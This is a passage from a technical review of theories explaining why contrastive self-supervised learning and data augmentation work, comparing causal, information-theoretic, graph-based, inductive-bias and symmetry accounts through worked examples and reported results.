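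*Addressing Feature Suppression* instead trains the network on a predictive task at the same time, so a few features that are good for matching are no longer enough. *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?* (2021) also studies how telling examples apart affects the features a network learns. It suggests comparing the biases of different self-supervised methods, which could help people choose one for a particular task.

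### When style carries information about the label

An image edit simulates an intervention only if it matches a change in a single hidden factor, which it may not. Someone may crop a photograph of an academic gown to change only the gown's position and size, but if only the mortarboard remains, the crop has also changed the photograph's subject. Crops that remove less of the image reduce this problem.

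Even a perfect edit can cost accuracy. A classifier loses nothing by ignoring style S if the content C already contains everything that style reveals about the label Y:

P(Y | C, S) = P(Y | C)

Suppose instead that an animal's outline at dusk is just as likely to be a cow's as a camel's, and that 90% of the animals on grass are cows. A classifier that ignores the landscape correctly labels about half of the dusk pictures taken on grass. One that uses the landscape correctly labels about 90% of them, as long as cows still make up 90% of the animals on grass. The habitat around a camera trap helps identify animals for the same reason.

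Full invariance is also too strict when the process that produces the label differs between environments. No fixed rule can then give the right probabilities everywhere. Goddard and Xiang propose a weaker requirement, in which only part of the rule stays the same:

P(Y = y | X = x) = ρ_y(x, ψ(x))

Labelled data from the training environments can determine the function ρ_y because it is the same in every environment. The function ψ may differ between environments, but it does not involve the label, so unlabelled data from the new environment are enough to estimate it.

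Suppose that, among 40-year-olds at any hospital, a blood test averages 10 in people who have a disease and 2 in people who don't. The share p who have the disease varies between hospitals. If the average result for this age group at a new hospital is 8, then

8 = 10p + 2(1 − p)

and p is 75%. If the average is 4, p is 25%. A rule that uses only age and gives the same answer at both hospitals is right 75% of the time at one and 25% at the other. A rule that adapts to the local average is right 75% of the time at both, and needs no diagnoses from either.

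This works because the test result is an effect of the disease, and the disease produces it in the same way everywhere. The method needs one fewer such effect than there are possible labels, which would be 999 for ImageNet. Goddard and Xiang offer a version that needs fewer by assuming a particular formula for the label's probabilities. Under the conditions they prove sufficient, the effects serve only to estimate local averages, so the prediction does not use the patient's own test result, although it would often be the best evidence available.

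In experiments on simulated data and measurements from the light tunnel, the method consistently beat both standard classifiers and methods that require full invariance. These datasets were labelled and had separately measured variables, so applying the method to photographs would first require recovering suitable variables from the pixels.

### What can be checked before training

Two checks can reveal some of these failures in advance, but both require a known task. One is to run pre-trained networks on altered pictures. Balestriero and colleagues did this with six networks on ImageNet and found that some classes tolerated much stronger alterations than others. Where no suitable network exists, an expert can try the task on altered pictures instead. If ornithologists can't name recoloured birds, recolouring removes information the task needs.

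One way to look for easy features without labels is to try matching the views in a batch by something simple, such as their average colour. If this finds most of the right pairs, a network could do the same and learn little else. When the camera or hospital each image came from is recorded, the selection test of Ilse and colleagues can show whether augmentation hides that source. Neither test shows whether the feature is useful. A recognizable habitat, for example, may be worth keeping.

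Other problems appear only after training. Kirichenko and colleagues recommend training a second network with milder augmentation and comparing how often each network misses a class or wrongly predicts it, because average accuracy can hide the difference.

Whether a factor is a nuisance depends on the later task and on where people will use the model. Nobody can tell from the pictures alone that a biologist will need to identify birds by colour, or that the next cameras will be in zoos, where habitat no longer predicts species. If the representation keeps colour, angle and texture, the later classifier has to learn which features to ignore from its own labelled data, in which a spurious feature may predict the label as well as a reliable one.

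## Explanations that need no causal assumptions

We can describe most of these failures without mentioning causes. For example, a background that appears in every crop makes views easy to match, regardless of why it is there. Several explanations of self-supervised learning and augmentation make no causal assumptions. They often predict the same results as the causal account, so telling them apart requires cases where the predictions differ.

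### Information that two views share

The mutual information between two views measures how much one reveals about the other:

I(X; Y) = E[log (p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y)))]

Suppose the two halves of a photograph share only one piece of information, whether the animal is a cow or a camel. If both animals are equally common, the halves share one bit, and a representation that keeps the shared information keeps the class. In *Learning deep representations by mutual information estimation and maximization*, Hjelm, Fedorov and colleagues (2018) trained networks to maximize an estimate of the information between an image and its representation. Contrastive learning seems to fit the same idea. If a batch contains K independently drawn pairs, log K minus the average contrastive loss is a lower bound on the information shared by the two views in a pair, so reducing the loss raises the bound.

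In *On Mutual Information Maximization for Representation Learning*, Tschannen, Djolonga and colleagues (2019) tested whether this explains the method's success. They used the top and bottom halves of handwritten digits as views, then fitted a linear classifier to the representation of the top half. Some of their networks were invertible, so they could not lose information. For these networks, the mutual information stayed the same throughout training, yet accuracy rose. They also trained an invertible network to make linear classification hard. A classifier fitted to its representation was less accurate than one fitted to the raw pixels, which reached about 85%, even though the representation kept all the information.

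The tightness of the bound depends on a *critic*, a function that scores whether two representations belong together. A more flexible critic allows a tighter bound, so it should help if information is what matters. Tschannen and colleagues tested two bounds. With one of them, the most flexible critic gave the highest estimate, but its representations barely beat the pixels. The simplest critic had a looser bound and better representations. The type of network also mattered. When both types were trained to the same value of the bound, a convolutional network, which applies small filters across the whole image, clearly beat a fully connected one. Both reached about 94% when trained with labels.

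One could rescue the account by counting only the information that a simple classifier can use, but then the classifier's limits become part of the explanation. Tschannen and colleagues prefer to view contrastive learning as a way of learning distances, where the choice of comparison examples matters. They cite speech research in which comparing recordings of the same speaker worked better than comparing recordings of different speakers, although this breaks the independence that the bound requires. The causal account also predicts this result, because the voice is useless for matching when every recording in a batch has the same speaker, as the scenery is in the matched batches of Qiang and colleagues.

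### A graph of possible views

Lee and colleagues explained predictive training by assuming that two parts of an example are nearly independent given the class and perhaps another hidden variable. Two crops of one photograph are usually much too similar to satisfy this assumption. *Provable Guarantees for Self-Supervised Deep Learning with Spectral Contrastive Loss* (HaoChen, Wei and colleagues, 2021) replaces it with an *augmentation graph*. The graph's nodes are all the views that augmentation could produce from any natural image, and the weight of the edge between two views is the probability of drawing them as a pair from the same image. Two very different French bulldogs may have no views in common, but a chain of other bulldogs, each similar to the next, can connect them. Edges between views of dogs and views of cats should be rare.

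Their training loss is

−2 E[f(x)·f(x⁺)] + E[(f(x)·f(x′))²]

where x and x⁺ are views of one image and x′ is a view of an independently chosen image. They prove that minimizing it amounts to spectral clustering, a standard way of finding well-connected groups in a graph. If few edges join different classes, and the representation has more dimensions than the graph has separate groups, a linear classifier makes few errors. As in ReLIC's theory, the classes can be broader than the groups.

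Shen, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Connect, Not Collapse*, work through a graph with four nodes: a clock sketch, a butterfly sketch, a clock photograph and a butterfly photograph. A tight crop can blur the difference between objects, and removing colour can make a photograph resemble a sketch. To put illustrative numbers on it, suppose that for any given view, the other view in its pair shows

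- the same object in the same medium 60% of the time
- the same object in the other medium 20% of the time
- the other object in the same medium 15% of the time
- the other object in the other medium 5% of the time.

A yes-or-no feature's score is the chance that two views agree on it minus the chance that they disagree. When the representation has limited room, the loss is lowest if the network keeps the highest-scoring features.

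| Feature | Views agree | Views disagree | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clock or butterfly | 80% | 20% | 0.6 |
| Sketch or photograph | 75% | 25% | 0.5 |
| Mixed: clock sketch and butterfly photograph, or the other two | 65% | 35% | 0.3 |

A feature with the same value for every picture scores 1, so it always takes up one dimension without being useful. With one more dimension, the network keeps the object, and with two more, it also keeps the medium.

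The theory takes the edge weights as given. *An Augmentation-Aware Theory for Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2025) argues that existing theories underuse the role of augmentation and rarely analyse particular augmentations mathematically.

### Transfer without invariant features

Suppose we train a classifier on labelled sketches and test it on photographs. The medium feature has the same value for every sketch, so it can't help separate the classes, and a classifier with a penalty on large weights gives it no weight. The classifier uses the object feature and labels both photographs correctly, even though the representation separates sketches from photographs perfectly.

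The result depends on the edges. If we swap the 20% and the 5%, the mixed feature scores 0.6, the medium 0.5 and the object 0.3, so the network keeps the mixed feature and the medium. The mixed feature separates the two sketches just as well, so the classifier uses it and mislabels both photographs.

A common approach to transfer is to train features that do not reveal the environment. Domain-adversarial neural networks (DANN) do this by penalizing any feature that helps to identify it. Shen and colleagues compared DANN with contrastive pre-training on unlabelled pictures from both environments, followed by fine-tuning on labelled pictures from one. These are accuracies in the other environment, with the same strong augmentations for both methods:

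| Benchmark | DANN | Contrastive pre-training |
|---|---|---|
| DomainNet (12 pairs of environments) | 45.8% | 44.9% |
| Living-17 | 71.3% | 75.1% |
| Entity-30 | 57.5% | 62.0% |
| STL-10 to CIFAR-10 | 55.2% | 75.4% |

On DomainNet, a classifier misidentified the environment 8% of the time from the contrastive features and 14% of the time from DANN's. Guessing would be wrong half the time, so DANN's features were also far from invariant. But the contrastive features transferred about as well even though the environment was easier to identify from them, which is hard to reconcile with the view that transfer requires invariance. Invariance is also not sufficient for transfer. If a network gives clock sketches the same representation as butterfly photographs, that representation doesn't show which medium an image came from, but a classifier using it would give the clocks and butterflies the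 same label.

A defender of the causal account can reply that ReLIC's theory requires an invariant *prediction*. In the four-picture example, the representation predicts the object equally well in both media, so it meets that requirement even though it also reveals the medium. The theorem about isolating content is also compatible with the result, because the medium counts as content if augmentation never changes it.

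The reply holds only if a classifier can use the features for class and environment separately. Shen and colleagues found that the weights of class classifiers and environment classifiers were nearly at right angles, with an average cosine similarity below 0.02. This is weak evidence by itself, since two random directions in a 2,000-dimensional space would typically give a similar figure. The stronger evidence is that classifiers for the same class, trained separately in the two environments, had similarities of 0.40 on Living-17 and 0.19 on DomainNet.

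Unlike the causal account, the graph account still predicts that augmentations can change the object without doing harm, as long as they change both the object and the medium even less often. In the causal model, changing the object violates an assumption. *Beyond Separability* (2022) weakens the graph's condition further, requiring only that views from different environments connect the same class more strongly than different classes.

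Shen and colleagues estimated these connections from how often classifiers confused the groups. For each pair of environments, they measured how much accuracy improved over the worst pair with the same target environment. A formula with two fitted exponents explained 78% of the variation in this improvement, but there were only 12 pairs. Stronger support comes from an experiment in which they pre-trained on the pictures whose environment was easiest to identify, which should do least to connect the two environments. Accuracy was 4% to 16% lower than with random subsets of the same size.

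All of this assumes unlabelled pictures from the new environment, which can't be collected before a camera trap is installed there. Shen and colleagues mention a camera-trap benchmark on which contrastive pre-training does not do well, and suggest that weak connections might be the reason.

### What the network contributes

*Understanding Contrastive Learning Requires Incorporating Inductive Biases* (Saunshi, Ash et al., 2022) argues that the data, augmentations and loss are not enough to explain contrastive learning. An explanation must also include *inductive bias*, the tendency of a network or training procedure to find some solutions and not others.

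In their example, an input is a list of +1s and −1s, and the first few entries determine the label. Augmentation keeps those entries and multiplies all the others by a random number between 0 and 1. This never changes a sign, so each view still identifies its original and no two inputs share a view, even though the augmentation looks like an ideal intervention on style. The graph therefore has a separate component for each input, and the loss again allows a network to scatter the classes at random.

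| Representation | Contrastive loss | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Constructed to be good | 4.939 | 100% |
| Constructed to be bad | 4.939 | 50% |
| Small neural network | 5.039 | 74.1% |
| Small neural network with weight decay | 5.040 | 89.5% |
| Linear model | 5.134 | 99.5% |

The linear model has the highest loss and the best accuracy of the three trained models, because it can't represent the solutions that scramble the classes.

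Real images may be close to this case. Saunshi and colleagues trained a network to identify which of 5,000 same-class CIFAR-10 pictures a view came from, and it was right more than 99.5% of the time. This is weaker evidence against the graph than it seems, because HaoChen and colleagues' chains can pass through pictures that nobody has taken, and 5,000 pictures are a sparse sample. Another experiment avoids that problem by adding to each picture a few pixels that act as an identifying code. A vision transformer and an MLP-Mixer used the code to reach a very low loss, but their accuracy on the real task fell to near chance. A ResNet did not use the code and had a higher loss, but still classified well.

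Later theories account for the network's architecture. HaoChen and Ma (2022) show in *A Theoretical Study of Inductive Biases in Contrastive Learning* that a network of limited capacity recovers the groups that suit its architecture and ignores many others. *The Loss Is Not Enough* (2026) finds that when pairs of views are not diverse enough, the contrastive loss fails to recover the geometry of the hidden factors, no matter how much data there is, unless the architecture constrains the solution.

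*A Theoretical Characterization of Optimal Data Augmentations in Self-Supervised Learning* (2024) starts from a desired representation and derives the augmentations that would produce it. These augmentations are recognizably different for different architectures. That is awkward for a purely causal account, because what counts as an intervention on the landscape depends on the scene and should be the same for every network.

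### Augmentation as symmetry

An older idea is that augmentation reduces random error. *A Group-Theoretic Framework for Data Augmentation* (Chen, Dobriban and Lee, 2019) considers alterations that leave the distribution of the data approximately unchanged. Mirroring pictures of cows does this if the cows face left as often as right. Augmentation then averages over all the versions of each picture. *On the Benefits of Invariance in Neural Networks* (2020) splits the variance of the estimated loss into variance between pictures and variance between versions of the same picture, and shows that averaging removes the second part. If the two parts are 3 and 1, averaging reduces the variance with n pictures from 4/n to 3/n, the same reduction as having a third more pictures.

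Unlike the worst-case argument, this explains why augmentation can help even when conditions have not changed. But the benefit shrinks as the amount of data grows. The explanation also assumes that altered pictures are as common as the originals, and recolouring a digit whose colour is correlated with its class deliberately breaks this assumption.

Cabannes, Kiani and colleagues (2023), in *The SSL Interplay*, treat augmentation and architecture as competing influences on what a network learns. In the simplest case, training selects the features with the highest value of

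agreement between views − w × complexity

The data and augmentations determine a feature's agreement, the architecture determines how complex the feature is for the network, and w sets the strength of regularization. If three features have agreements of 0.9, 0.75 and 0.5 and complexities of 0.4, 0.25 and 0.125, the network learns the first when w is below 1, the second when w is between 1 and 2, and the third when w is above 2. The same augmentations can therefore produce different representations.

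Cabannes and colleagues' analysis of cropping also differs from the causal one. They consider features that depend on combining distant parts of a picture likely to be spurious, and cropping eliminates these features. They suggest smaller crops for tasks that depend on fine detail, such as identifying species. In their analysis, cropping builds in a preference for local features and doesn't have to correspond to any change in the scene.

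### Is the causal language redundant?

If "intervention on style" only means "an alteration that keeps the label", the causal vocabulary may add nothing. Von Kügelgen and colleagues' proof does not need their causal model. In *Improving Self-Supervised Learning by Characterizing Idealized Representations*, Dubois, Hashimoto and colleagues state what a representation needs for a simple classifier to be perfect on every task that the augmentations leave unchanged, and their condition is in terms of augmentations and tasks. Causal researchers raise the objection too. In their work on the invariance principle, Yao and colleagues show that 30 existing results about recovering hidden variables follow from one general theorem about invariance. In a simulation, methods that supposedly required interventions needed only some distributions to stay the same, whether or not a valid intervention had produced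 the data. They add that learning which variable causes which often does require causal assumptions.

The two vocabularies lead to different predictions when there is confounding. In the earlier example from Akbar and colleagues, adding noise to the irrelevant input X₂ lowered the error because a hidden variable C affected both inputs and the outcome. If an unrelated variable of the same variance replaces C in the outcome, regression finds the true effects with or without the noise, so augmentation doesn't help. X₂ has no effect on the outcome in either case, so the symmetry is the same and only the confounding differs. Reduced variance can't explain the gain in the first case, because the calculation assumes unlimited data. In their experiments, Akbar and colleagues also kept the augmented dataset the same size as the original.

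A different argument concerns invariances that nobody can produce by editing. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, call a predictor f counterfactually invariant if its output would be the same in any counterfactual that changes a nuisance Z. Without edited examples, one can only penalize statistical dependence between f(X) and Z. They prove that the right penalty depends on the causal structure:

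- If the label Y causes the input, f(X) must be independent of Z among examples with the same label.
- If the input causes the label and a hidden variable affects both Y and Z, f(X) must be independent of Z overall.
- If the input causes the label and the link between Y and Z is purely spurious, arising only from how people selected the examples, the condition is again independence given the label.

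Suppose a classifier predicts whether film reviews are positive, where the reviewer's opinion causes the text and genre is the nuisance. The data contain equal numbers of romance and horror reviews, and 80% of the romance reviews and 40% of the horror reviews are positive. A perfect classifier would match these percentages, so its output would depend on genre overall but not among reviews with the same opinion. Forcing it to label the same share of reviews positive in both genres would make it misclassify at least 20% of all reviews.

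The causal direction is reversed when predicting how many readers will find a product review helpful, because the votes come after the text. Suppose sentiment is the nuisance, and people who buy books both write more cheerful reviews and vote more generously. The output of a predictor that relies on writing quality is then independent of sentiment overall. Among reviews with many votes, however, the badly written ones are more often about books and so more often cheerful. Requiring independence given the votes would penalize this predictor for a dependence that comes from conditioning on the votes.

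In both tasks, changing the nuisance should not change the prediction, but this shared symmetry does not determine which penalty to use. However, someone who can reliably rewrite a horror review as a romance review can penalize the difference between the two versions directly, without choosing a causal graph. The causal structure matters most when good augmentations are unavailable.

Even the right penalty may not make a predictor counterfactually invariant, because it enforces conditions that Veitch and colleagues describe as necessary but not sufficient. *Results on Counterfactual Invariance* (2023) shows that satisfying these conditions gives little assurance of how invariant the predictor is.

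The distinction between symmetry and causal explanations may also depend on what the symmetry applies to. *Symmetries and Causality* (2026) builds causal models from transformations that leave a mechanism unchanged, and recovers ordinary interventions as a special case. Mirroring a photograph is a symmetry of the data, whereas replacing the rule that places animals in landscapes, while leaving the camera unchanged, is a symmetry of the process that produces the photographs. A list of label-preserving edits does not describe that process.
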